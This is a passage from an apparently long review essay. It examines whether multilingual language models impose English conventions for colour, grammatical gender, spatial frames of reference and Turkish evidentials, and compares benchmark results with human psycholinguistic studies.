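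For the main experiment, the researchers showed 957 colours to six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and collected 100 answers for each colour. They repeated this in nine languages besides English, then counted the terms that all the models used in each language.

| Language | Terms used by all models |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
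| Italian, Portuguese | 7 |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to training data dominated by English and Chinese. This is plausible, since Chinese developers made five of the six models. French speakers have more than six colour words, so the languages cannot explain the gap.

The counts exaggerate the gap, however, because a word drops off the list if even one model avoids it. The French list lacks "vert", the ordinary word for green, and the Italian and Portuguese lists also lack a plain word for green, even though green was the colour the models mentioned most often in all three languages. One model may have preferred phrases such as "light green", or the researchers may have counted different forms of a word as separate terms. The researchers caution that including models that are weaker in a language shrinks the lists.

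The results show at most a poorer vocabulary, which is degradation. To detect imposition, the researchers would have had to locate the boundary between, for example, two Russian terms and compare it with where Russian speakers put it. Paramei (2017) collected suitable data by asking Russian speakers to name colours from a set of 600 and calculating the average position of each of the 12 basic Russian terms, including both blues. Several of these positions differ from those of the 11 basic English terms. If a model's Russian colour words were centred on the English positions, that would be good evidence of imposition.

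### Colour inside the models

A model might use English categories in its middle layers even if its choice of words doesn't show them. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined the vectors of six models as they processed colour descriptions. Many of the descriptions came from a study in which speakers of ten languages named colours, with answers such as "dark green" or its equivalent. The researchers asked how well the arrangement of colours in one language matched the arrangement in another, and how well it matched human perception.

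They first turned the distance d between each pair of descriptions, i and j, into a similarity:

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is set to the typical distance in the collection, so that spaces of different sizes can be compared. This gives a table of similarities for each language. After adjusting the tables to have the same average and overall size, the researchers multiplied matching entries and added up the results:

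A = Σᵢⱼ K₁(i, j) K₂(i, j)

The score A is 1 if the two tables have exactly the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The average scores between languages were:

| Model | Input | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
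| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Agreement was highest at the input, whereas Wu and colleagues, among others, had found that languages share most in the middle layers. The different measures could explain this. Wu and colleagues compared each sentence directly with its translation, while Loyola and colleagues compared patterns of similarity within each language, which can match without any shared meaning. For example, "light blue" and "dark blue" have similar vectors at the input because both contain "blue", as do the Spanish "azul claro" and "azul oscuro" because both contain "azul". The high scores at the input may therefore reflect repeated words more than a common concept of colour.

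To measure the fit with human perception, Loyola and colleagues replaced one of the tables with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equal to people. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the score peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last. Peak scores were about three to four times higher for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal". The researchers conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour more than how colours look.

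That conclusion concerns the geometry of the vectors, not all the information in the models. A simple classifier using the vectors at layer 6 of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Marjieh and colleagues also collected GPT-4's ratings of how similar pairs of colours are, and these reproduced the colour wheel.

The agreement between languages also cannot show whether the shared arrangement is English, because the languages would agree whether they had adopted English colour categories or their speakers were describing the same visible world. A more direct test would check whether siniy and goluboy lie further apart than "dark blue" and "light blue" in the same model. Loyola and colleagues had only 200 Russian descriptions, against 4,677 English ones, and their averages over many colours and language pairs could easily miss a single boundary like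 this.

### The key and the bridge

Grammatical gender usually has little to do with what an inanimate noun means. *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* notes that the word for the sun is feminine in German, masculine in Spanish and neuter in Russian and Ukrainian. Speakers still have to keep track of gender because it determines the form of articles, adjectives and other words. Lera Boroditsky and colleagues argued in 2003 that this habit influences how people think of objects.

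Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, describes their best-known experiment. The researchers chose 24 nouns that have opposite genders in German and Spanish. Native speakers of each language gave the first three adjectives that came to mind for each noun, and English speakers then rated the adjectives as masculine or feminine. "Key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. German speakers reportedly described keys as hard, heavy and jagged, and Spanish speakers described them as beautiful, elegant and fragile. The pattern was reversed for "bridge", which is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish. The experiment took place entirely in English, so a real effect would mean that gender influences people even when they use a language without grammatical gender.

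Boroditsky and colleagues only summarised their experiment on the key and the bridge in a book chapter, as Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch noted in 2014 when they reported two failed attempts to replicate it. The example is still widely repeated, although other researchers could not properly examine the experiment's data and materials.

Research on gender as a whole is more mixed. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* quotes a 2019 review of 43 pieces of experimental research, in which Samuel, Cole and Eacott judged the influence of gender on concepts to be "strongly task- and context-dependent". Some researchers found effects only in languages with two genders, others only for animals. Grammatical gender matches the sex of 78 per cent of the figures artists have used to personify ideas. But an artist who paints Death as a person often has to choose a sex, and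 the noun's gender is an easy way to decide. Pinker's objection to the colour experiments applies here too, because people may use grammar to make an arbitrary choice without thinking of the thing itself as male or female.

### Gender in large collections of text

If a noun's gender affects which adjectives come to mind, it might also affect which words people use around the noun in writing. Kann tested this on the Wikipedia editions of nine languages. She first reduced every word to its dictionary form, because Spanish "bonita" (pretty) would otherwise show that the noun it describes is feminine. She then represented each noun by a vector based on the words around it and trained a classifier to predict gender from the vector. With the original word forms, the classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. With dictionary forms, it did no better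 than that guess in any language.

 Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns and Their*, came to the opposite result for six languages: German and Spanish, which Boroditsky's team had compared, and Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. The researchers counted which adjectives occurred with nouns of each gender and calculated the mutual information between the two:

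MI(G; A) = Σ_g Σ_a p(g, a) log₂ [p(g, a) / (p(g) p(a))]

Here p(g, a) is the probability that a noun of gender g occurs with adjective a, and p(g) and p(a) are the separate probabilities of the gender and the adjective. The result is zero if knowing the gender doesn't help predict the adjective. For inanimate nouns, it ranged from 0.02 bits in Polish to 0.07 in Spanish. The researchers shuffled the nouns' genders 10,000 times to test for chance, and the real figure was significantly higher than with shuffled genders in all six languages.

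Direct counts can probably detect weaker associations than Kann's classifier could, which may explain the disagreement. But Williams and colleagues did not examine whether the adjectives fitted gender stereotypes, and mutual information cannot show causation. The meaning of a noun could explain the whole association. Most common fruits have feminine names in Spanish, for example, and people often describe fruit as ripe. "Ripe" would then occur more often with feminine nouns even if nobody thought of fruit as female.

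Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate gender from meaning. They trained a model to predict adjectives from a noun's gender and a vector for its meaning, then asked which adjectives it would predict if every noun kept its meaning but had gender g:

p(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) p(n)

The sum runs over all noun meanings n, so each gender is paired with the same mixture of meanings. Any remaining difference between the genders should come from gender itself.

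| Language | Association before controlling for meaning | After controlling for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 |

After controlling for meaning, almost no association remained between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it. The meaning vectors came from text, so they might already have absorbed an influence of gender, which the control would then remove. Stanczak and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors built from WordNet, a family of databases that record relations between word meanings, and the remaining association was even smaller. Those vectors were a rather crude measure of meaning, and people may describe bridges more freely elsewhere than in encyclopedia articles. Even so, this is the strongest of the three text studies, and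 it counts against the idea that gender guides the choice of adjectives.

### Adjectives chosen by models

Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, gave a version of Boroditsky's task to Mistral-7B, a small and now old model. They asked it to describe common nouns in ten languages, translated its adjectives into English to remove grammatical endings, and trained a classifier to predict each noun's gender from them. Accuracy ranged from 54 per cent in Hindi to 69 per cent in Greek. When they trained the classifier on nine languages and tested it on the tenth, accuracy ranged from 49 per cent in Hindi, no better than chance, to 63 per cent in Portuguese. Llama-2 gave similar averages.

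Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the models have similar gender biases in different languages, but there are simpler explanations for their results. "Brave" and "dedicated" appeared mainly with masculine nouns, which suggests that some of the nouns referred to people, whose sex often determines grammatical gender. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish also inherited many nouns from Latin with the same gender. The moon is feminine in all four, so a classifier that has learned how the model describes the moon in three of them can more easily predict the noun's gender in the fourth. The researchers also did not control for meaning, which had accounted for nearly all of the association in human text.

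The experiment also cannot show whether English influenced the models. A model can impose an English distinction on another language only if speakers of that language draw the distinction differently. Because the replications failed, no difference has been established between how German, Spanish and English speakers describe a bridge. If a model chose the same adjectives in all three languages, it might be following English or describing bridges as speakers of each language do.

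A language model learns which words occur together, whatever the reason. It would associate "elegant" with the German word for a bridge if German speakers thought of bridges as feminine, but also if German writers had more elegant bridges to describe or had read about Boroditsky's experiment. Similarly, GPT-4 could learn when Russians write "siniy" and "goluboy" whether or not those words make Russians faster at telling blues apart, so its success does not confirm linguistic relativity. Its success also does not rule out that it imposes English categories, because a model may name both blues correctly when asked for a colour term and still group a siniy cup with a goluboy cup when it sorts objects by colour in Russian.

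## How languages and models describe where things are

The best evidence that a model has followed an English convention in another language comes from questions about where objects are. In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, answered such questions in Tamil and Hausa, and its answers fitted the English convention better than the conventions that speakers of those languages prefer. Judging whether English was the cause requires knowing how the conventions differ and what else could have produced the same answers.

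### Three frames of reference

A frame of reference is the system of directions a speaker uses to say where one thing is relative to another. The linguist Stephen Levinson and colleagues surveyed more than twenty languages and distinguished intrinsic, relative and absolute frames. Shusterman and Li summarise this classification in *A framework for work on frames of reference*.

An intrinsic frame relies on the parts of the reference object. A ball in front of a car in this sense is beyond the headlights, wherever the speaker is standing. A relative frame adds a viewer, so a ball left of a cup for someone on one side of a table is right of it for someone on the other side. An absolute frame relies on fixed directions such as north or uphill, and the description stays true when the car turns round or the speaker moves. English speakers use absolute terms for cities but seldom for cups. Speakers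 of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use them for both, because their language has no words for left and right.

In Levinson's classification, "the ball is to my left" is intrinsic, because the speaker is both the viewer and the reference object. Shusterman and Li would group it with "the ball is to the left of the cup", because both phrases depend on the speaker's body. This difference in classification became important in a dispute about experiments on people.

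### Two balls under three conventions

A ball has no front of its own, so anyone who uses a relative frame has to give it one. Lee and colleagues describe three ways of deriving the ball's directions from the viewer's. If f is the direction in which the viewer is looking and r is the direction to the viewer's right, the ball's directions are:

- reflected (English): front = −f, right = r
- rotated (Tamil): front = −f, right = −r
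- translated (Hausa): front = f, right = r

Translation gives the ball the same front, back, left and right as the viewer. Reflection reverses only front and back, as a mirror does. Rotation also reverses left and right, as if the ball were a person facing the viewer, whose right hand is on the viewer's left.

Suppose a viewer looks north at a blue ball with a red ball nearby. The table shows how speakers would describe the red ball's position relative to the blue one.

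| Position of the red ball | English | Tamil | Hausa | Absolute frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the blue ball | Behind | Behind | In front | North |
| Between the blue ball and the viewer | In front | In front | Behind | South |
| On the viewer's left | Left | Right | Left | West |
| On the viewer's right | Right | Left | Right | East |

Tamil differs from English only for left and right, so a test in Tamil that asked only about front and back would miss any English influence. Hausa differs from English only for front and back, and its usage is less strict than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues note that Hausa also permits the English-like use of front and back, although speakers favour it less and may find it confusing.

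### Experiments with rotated tables

People who usually describe objects in one frame might also remember them in that frame. Levinson, Penelope Brown, Eric Pederson and colleagues tested this in several communities in the 1990s. Li and Gleitman (2002) describe the experiments in detail and criticise them in *Turning the tables*. Some participants spoke Tseltal, a Mayan language, in Tenejapa in southern Mexico. The land there slopes down from south to north, and Tseltal speakers call the more southerly of two objects the "uphill" one, even on flat ground. Others spoke Dutch. Dutch speakers, like English speakers, usually describe objects on a table with "left" and "right".

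Each participant memorised a row of three toy animals all facing the same way, for example north, which was also to the participant's right. The experimenter removed the animals and, after a short delay, led the participant to a second table, where the participant faced the opposite direction. The participant then had to set up the animals "in the same way as before". Somebody who remembered them as facing right would now make them face south, while somebody who remembered them as facing north would make them face left. Dutch speakers overwhelmingly preserved left and right, and Tseltal speakers overwhelmingly preserved the compass direction.

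Li and Gleitman objected that the groups differed in more than language. The Tenejapans had done the task outdoors, on their hill and near a large house, while the Dutch speakers had done it in a laboratory. Li and Gleitman therefore tested speakers of one language in different surroundings. Ten American students did the task in an almost bare room with the blinds down, and most preserved left and right. Another ten could see the university library through the window, and twenty worked outdoors. About half of each of these two groups preserved the compass direction instead. Compared with the group with the blinds down, the outdoor group differed significantly, and the group with the view fell just short of a statistically significant difference.

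In another experiment, a toy pair of kissing ducks stood on each table. Students behaved like the Dutch speakers when the ducks were always on their right, and like the Tenejapans when the ducks were always at the south end. Visible landmarks can therefore change how speakers of a single language solve the problem. But the students in the second group may just have remembered whether the animals faced the ducks, which requires no sense of north.

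Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) replied in *Returning the tables* that the most plausible explanation for the pattern across cultures was still that different languages lead people to code space differently. Later work supports the pattern itself. Bohnemeyer and Levinson write in *Framing Whorf* that a team including Li and Gleitman found the same preference when it repeated the original task in Tenejapa. They also describe an experiment by Haun and colleagues (2011) with speakers of Dutch and of Haiǁom, a Namibian language that usually uses absolute terms. When the number of objects to remember rose from three to eight, the Haiǁom speakers preserved compass directions even more consistently. The researchers also tried to train each group to use the other's system, but failed.

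### Using a frame that one's language disfavours

People who prefer one frame may still be able to use another. In 2011, Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tseltal speakers tasks with only one correct solution. In one, participants memorised a card with two coloured dots and carried it in a closed box to a second table, turning halfway round on the way. They then had to choose the card with the same orientation as the one in the box. Some turned the box with them, and others kept it facing the same way in the room. Those who turned the box did slightly better, although Tseltal has almost no relative terms.

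Bohnemeyer and Levinson answered that this task did not require a relative frame. Participants could remember which part of the card was nearest to which hand, and in Levinson's classification "near my left hand" is intrinsic. Tseltal has many intrinsic terms. Keeping track of one's own hands while turning is also easier than keeping track of the room. Telling a shape from its mirror image is harder without a relative frame, and in a 1994 experiment only one of 16 Tseltal speakers learned to distinguish them reliably. Thirteen continued to accept mirror images after explicit training.

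The 2011 team also argued that "make it the same" is ambiguous, so participants may guess which solution the experimenter wants from how people around them usually talk. Language would then affect how they understood the instruction, but not how they remembered the animals. Bohnemeyer and Levinson consider this implausible, because people asked to set up a desk "the same way" in another part of a room do not consider how common the words "left" and "north" are. Gleitman and Papafragou argue more generally that language is less detailed than thought, so a Tseltal speaker who says only that a cup is uphill may also know which hand it is nearer.

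Children can easily learn kinds of spatial terms that their language seldom uses for nearby objects. Shusterman and Li taught English-speaking four-year-olds two invented words, "ziv" and "kern", by telling them, for instance, that one arm was their ziv arm and the other their kern arm. After the children turned halfway round, most called the other arm the ziv arm, as if the words named fixed directions like north and south. One girl left the room, told her mother that she had learned ziv and kern, and pointed correctly in both directions.

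The human evidence therefore suggests that people tend to prefer the frame their language uses, but not that they are unable to use others. It leaves open how much of the preference comes from language and how much from landscape or way of life. The most relevant finding for language models may be that people, too, can carry a spatial convention from a dominant language into another. In a 2014 study cited by Lee and colleagues, speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used the reflected convention, which is usual in Spanish, more often in their native language.

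### The COMFORT test

Lee and colleagues built their test, COMFORT, from computer-generated pictures. In the simplest scenes, one ball moves around another in steps of 10 degrees, which gives 36 pictures. Other scenes contain a basketball, a woman facing right and one of ten things with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a chair. The answer to a question about the basketball's position can depend on whether the model adopts the viewpoint of the camera, the woman or the object.

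The models had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the basketball was behind the car. Because models tend to say yes too readily, the researchers also used the probabilities behind the answers. For each picture i, they calculated

pᵢ = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

and rescaled the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They compared each rescaled value, p̂ᵢ, with how well the word should fit the picture under a given convention:

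λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's actual position and the exact direction that the word names. For "behind", λ is 1 when the ball is exactly behind the reference object, 0.5 when it is directly to one side and 0 when it is exactly in front. The error is the root mean square difference between the two values:

ε = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − λᵢ)²]

The researchers multiplied the errors by 100. A perfect fit would score 0, and random answers scored about 46. Since λ depends on the convention, they could score the same answers under the English, Tamil and Hausa conventions and see which fitted best.

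They first tested nine models in English. In the two-ball scenes, six models' answers fit the reflected convention better, with errors of 20.0 to 33.0, compared with 34.5 to 49.7 for the translated one. The answers of the other three, all from the BLIP family, did not clearly fit one convention better than the other, partly because these models often misjudged which objects were in the pictures. When a scene contained an object with a front and the question did not mention a viewpoint, the same six models tended to answer from the camera's viewpoint.

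The models did badly when they had to adopt a viewpoint other than the camera's. GPT-4o was right 78 per cent of the time when the question specified the camera's viewpoint. When the question specified the woman's or the object's viewpoint, all nine models were right about half the time, which is what guessing would produce.

Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using the scenes with objects that have a front and no stated viewpoint. They kept only the pictures in which the basketball was exactly in front of, behind, left of or right of the object. GPT-4o tended to use a relative frame in nearly every language, although its answers were close to random in a few, such as Amharic and Kurdish. The table gives its errors in three languages, scored both from the camera's viewpoint and by the object's own front.

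| Convention used for scoring | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected (English) | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Rotated (Tamil) | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Translated (Hausa) | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Object's own front (intrinsic) | 50.9 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

### Imposition or inflexibility

A weak command of Tamil and Hausa cannot by itself explain these results. The reflected and rotated conventions differ only in left and right, so the gap between their errors shows how strongly GPT-4o favoured the English use of left and right. That gap was 21.5 points in English and 14.8 in Tamil. The reflected and translated conventions differ only in front and back, and the gap between their errors was 17.9 points in English and 12.0 in Hausa. GPT-4o therefore favoured the English convention about two-thirds as strongly in Tamil and Hausa as in English. Guessing would not have produced a consistent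 gap.

The comparison with native speakers is less secure. The Tamil and Hausa conventions apply to things without a front, such as balls, but the multilingual test involved cars, horses and chairs, which have fronts. Hausa speakers might well locate a basketball near a car by the car's own front. Lee and colleagues took the human conventions from earlier research, so they have no answers from Hausa or Tamil speakers about these pictures.

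The questions may also have been unnatural. Google Translate produced them, and the researchers checked them by translating them back into English. That check would catch a badly wrong word, but a phrase can translate back correctly even if no Hausa speaker would use it to ask about a basketball and a car.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had only one way of describing pictures and used it in every language, just as it kept the camera's viewpoint when an English question specified another. Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from image captions, because people naturally describe a picture on a screen from their own viewpoint. Models could learn it from captions in any language. GPT-4o's answers fitted the reflected convention slightly better in Turkish (33.6) and Swahili (34.2) than in English.

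However, difficulty with other viewpoints does not fully explain the Hausa answers. GPT-4o could have followed the Hausa convention from the camera's viewpoint by swapping the words for "in front of" and "behind", which requires knowing how Hausa speakers use them. Lee and colleagues point out that developers rely heavily on machine-translated captions to train multilingual models of this kind, and such captions would teach a model to use the Hausa words as English speakers use theirs.

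Imposition is therefore a plausible explanation, but the test does not establish it. A better test would use the two-ball scenes, with questions written by native speakers. It would also check whether the model can follow the Hausa convention when given English questions that explain it. If a model could do this but still used the English convention in Hausa, inflexibility would no longer be a good explanation.

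### Newer models and absolute frames

GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody seems to have repeated the multilingual test on its successors. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) still describes large drops in performance when models have to use the viewpoint of a person or object in a picture, but its evidence includes COMFORT itself.

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In every language, the models did far worse on questions about viewpoints and directions than on simple facts about objects. GPT-4o answered about 32 per cent of the viewpoint questions correctly in English, 36 per cent in Korean and Arabic, and 23 per cent in Spanish. English was not clearly ahead, and Spanish was well behind even though it shares the reflected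 convention with English.

People did no better. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes, and nobody answered a viewpoint question correctly. Skipped questions counted as wrong. Such questions seem to test how much of a scene a person or model can keep track of, so failing them is not evidence of English influence. Pan and colleagues also classified Japanese as a language that favours intrinsic frames, but the experiments described by Li and Gleitman grouped it with Dutch as a language that favours relative frames. Comparisons based on these classifications would therefore be unreliable.

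Languages that mainly use absolute frames could provide a clearer test, but Lee and colleagues left these frames out because they cause little ambiguity. A model that described a cup on a table as left of a plate in Guugu Yimithirr would be using a distinction the language does not make. The test would have to tell the model where north is, since a picture of a table does not show it. The model would also have to reason correctly about compass directions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 models on this, and even those built for step-by-step reasoning were not fully reliable. Confusing east with west in Guugu Yimithirr would be degradation, since English also distinguishes the two.

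### Words for containment and support

Languages also differ in how they group spatial relations such as a cup on a table, a ring on a finger and a fish in a bowl. In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with native speakers on such scenes. They asked the model to choose a spatial term for each scene in 23 languages. The scenes included 71 drawings that linguists have used since the 1990s, and at least 13 speakers of each of seven languages had already described them.

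In six of the seven languages, more than 90 per cent of the model's terms matched the answer of at least one speaker. This is a lenient standard, because one unusual answer is enough for a match. The researchers also calculated the proportion of speakers who had given the model's term. This was close to the best possible score in English, Chinese, French and Japanese, but further below it in Dutch and Spanish.

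On the lenient standard, the model did worse in Korean. For 15 drawings, it gave only the general location marker -에, which no Korean speaker had used by itself. Speakers often chose verbs instead, such as one meaning "fitted on" for the ring and one meaning "hanging" for a telephone on a wall. In Spanish, the model answered "en" for 41 of the 71 drawings. "En" can mean "in", "on" or "at", and Spanish speakers often preferred a more specific word, such as "sobre" for the cup on the table or "adentro" for the fish in the bowl.

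These mismatches do not look like imposition, because Gemini used words like "sobre" and "adentro" too rarely. English speakers must choose between "in" and "on", so a model that applied this distinction to Spanish would have used such words too often.

The form of the question may still have favoured English habits. The instructions were in English, included an English term for every scene and asked for a single spatial term. This format suits languages that rely on prepositions better than Korean, where a verb may express the relation. Even European languages do not always use prepositions in the same places. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) examined 1,312 spatial prepositions in Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*. They could match only 580 to prepositions in all three translations they studied (English, German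 and Serbian). The others could not be matched mainly because at least one translation expressed the relation in another way.

When Li, Carstensen and colleagues removed the drawings and gave Gemini only the names of the two objects, its average match in the seven languages barely changed, falling from 0.91 to 0.90. The model could have relied on what people usually say about cups and tables, or on the English terms, which were still in the instructions. A more demanding test would omit those terms and show unusual arrangements, such as a cup stuck to the underside of a table, so that the model could not infer the spatial relation from the objects' names.

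## Grammatical marking of how the speaker knows

English speakers can report that Ahmet saw Ali without indicating how they know. In Turkish, the end of the verb usually gives some indication, as Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, illustrate with this pair:

- *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü*: Ahmet saw Ali, and the speaker witnessed it.
- *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*: Ahmet saw Ali, and the speaker heard about it or worked it out.

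The two endings are evidentials, which are grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something. Linguists write them as -DI and -mIş, with capitals for sounds that change to match the rest of the word. About a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, according to *Relations Between Language and Cognition* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2020). Tuyuka, a language of Colombia and Brazil, has five, which show whether the speaker saw something, heard it happening, inferred it from traces, learned it from somebody else or reasonably assumes it.

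If a translator renders both *gördü* and *görmüş* as "saw", English readers can't tell whether the speaker was there. English words such as "reportedly" and "apparently" are only partial substitutes. "Reportedly" means that somebody told the speaker, whereas -mIş also covers inference and surprise, and Turkish speakers use it to tell folktales, jokes and dreams. Matsui and Fitneva (2009) write in *Knowing How We Know* that evidentials carry more abstract information than phrases such as "I saw". When translating from English, "Ahmet saw Ali" doesn't indicate which Turkish ending to use.

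A model that imposed English habits on Turkish would probably use one ending, most likely -DI, whatever the speaker's evidence. Researchers can recognise this as an error only if they know when Turkish speakers use -DI.

### The dispute over -DI

On the traditional account, -DI marks direct evidence. Some linguists argue instead that it is a plain past tense. Listeners may still infer that the speaker was there, since a speaker who had only heard about the event could have used -mIş.

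Turkish speakers do not strictly follow the traditional account. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, asked 12 of them to describe photographs. Some photographs showed an event, such as a woman wrapping a present, and others showed only its result, such as the woman sitting next to the wrapped present. In past-tense descriptions, speakers used -DI for 73 per cent of the events they saw and -mIş for 64 per cent of those they had to infer. They used -mIş less often when the evidence was almost as good as seeing the event, such as when a bubble floating beside a woman made it obvious that she had just blown it.

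The dispute affects how serious a model's overuse of -DI would be. If -DI is only a past tense, the model leaves out information, as English speakers often do, but if it marks direct evidence, the model's sentences falsely imply that somebody witnessed the event.

### How children learn evidentials

Ayhan Aksu-Koç did much of the research on how children learn these endings, some of it with Slobin in the 1980s. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings. Turkish children begin to use -DI between the ages of one and a half and two, and -mIş a few months later. At four they recognise that a speaker who uses -mIş did not witness the event, but they cannot explain the choice of ending until they are five or six.

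Children can use the endings well before they fully understand them. In an experiment that Ünal and Papafragou describe, three-year-olds watched a puppet theatre and used -DI for events they saw and -mIş for events that took place behind a closed curtain. But when an experimenter described one of two videos, adults could tell from the ending which video it was, while children aged three to six could not. Ünal and Papafragou explain that speakers need to know only their own source of information, whereas listeners have to work out the speaker's.

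If having to choose an ending trains children to keep track of how they know things, Turkish and Korean children should learn to do this earlier than English-speaking children. *The Relationship between Source Memory and Linguistic Encoding of Source* concluded that Turkish children do, but its data on English-speaking children came from a separate 2002 study, so the conditions may have differed.

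Direct comparisons provide little evidence that grammatical marking of how the speaker knows gives children an advantage. In 2007, Papafragou and colleagues hid a toy in a doll's house and either showed three- and four-year-olds where it was or told them. English-speaking children reported how they knew just as accurately as Korean-speaking children. Ünal and Papafragou later found no difference between Turkish- and English-speaking four-year-olds who had to work out events from clues such as footprints in snow.

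Kandemirci and colleagues tested 50 children from Turkey and 50 from the UK. The two groups scored similarly on identifying sources, with averages of 57 per cent for the Turkish children and 61 per cent for the British ones. Turkish children who used -DI correctly more often tended to identify sources better. The Turkish group did better on tests of whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief, averaging 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for the British group. But the children's use of evidentials did not predict their false-belief scores, and children in Turkey and the UK differ in much besides language.

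### Memory for sources in adults

Evidence for an effect on adults comes mainly from sentence-reading experiments. In *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) showed participants 30 sentences and later asked whether each had appeared in a first-hand or a second-hand form. The Turkish sentences ended in -DI (first-hand) or -mIş (second-hand). The English ones used a plain past tense ("Mary missed her flight") or added an adverb ("Mary allegedly missed her flight"). The table shows how often participants who recognised a sentence also remembered its form.

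| Group | First-hand sentences | Second-hand sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 62% | 66% |
| Turkish speakers | 65% | 42% |
| Turkish–English bilinguals, tested in Turkish | 67% | 40% |

Tosun and colleagues argue that Turkish speakers pay less attention to second-hand information because their grammar marks it as less certain. Ünal and colleagues object that the English speakers only had to notice an extra word, while the Turkish speakers had to remember which of two short suffixes a sentence had. The figures are compatible with this objection. Turkish speakers remembered a sentence as having -DI about 65 per cent of the time when it did, and about 58 per cent of the time when it actually had -mIş. They seem to have remembered little about the endings and favoured -DI when unsure.

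In a second experiment, Tosun and colleagues tested 27 bilinguals in both languages. The bilinguals remembered the form of second-hand sentences 68 per cent of the time in English but only 42 per cent of the time in Turkish. The 11 who had learned English after the age of 12 scored lower in English (57 per cent) than the 16 who had learned it earlier (74 per cent). People may therefore carry a habit from Turkish into English, though 11 late learners are too few to establish this.

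Ünal and colleagues tested memory without using sentences. They showed 48 English speakers and 48 Turkish speakers photographs of the results of events, then photographs of the events themselves, and asked whether they had seen those events before. Both groups often believed they had seen something they had only inferred. They were equally accurate, and were wrong about 36 per cent of the time. A further experiment with more training produced the same result.

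The memory effect therefore appears when people read sentences with evidentials but not when they remember photographs. Ünal and Papafragou conclude that evidentials affect how people think while using language but do not change their underlying concepts. This resembles thinking for speaking, except that participants were reading rather than preparing to speak.

### The Turkish trust benchmark

Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether the choice between -DI and -mIş also depends on how much the speaker trusts a source. They asked 75 Turkish speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's text-message alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The information is second-hand in both sentences, but most people would trust the municipality more. The participants completed 3,000 such sentences, not counting fillers.

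| Source | -DI | -mIş | Other answers | -DI as share of marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 727 | 347 | 426 | 67.7% |
| Untrusted | 548 | 509 | 443 | 51.8% |

Participants used -DI more often than -mIş even though they had witnessed none of these events. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that -DI strictly marks direct evidence, although Karakaş and Şimşek say their results do not settle the dispute.

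They explain the effect of trust by how firmly speakers commit themselves to a claim. Let M be the set of possible situations that fit a speaker's information, and let p be the claim that the water is off. The speaker fully accepts p if it is true in every situation in M:

∀w ∈ M: p(w)

If the water is off in some of these situations and on in others, the speaker has not ruled out that it is on. An official alert may be enough to rule this out, which favours -DI, but a neighbour's remark may not be, which favours -mIş.

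Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten models 200 sentences of this kind, three times each. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of 2026. One prompt asked for any suitable verb and another for a verb in the past tense. A third asked the model to choose between option A, ending in -DI, and option B, ending in -mIş. The table gives -DI as a percentage of marked answers for six models, first with trusted and then with untrusted sources.

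| Model | Any verb | Past-tense verb | Choice of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.5 → 88.9 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 66.3 |
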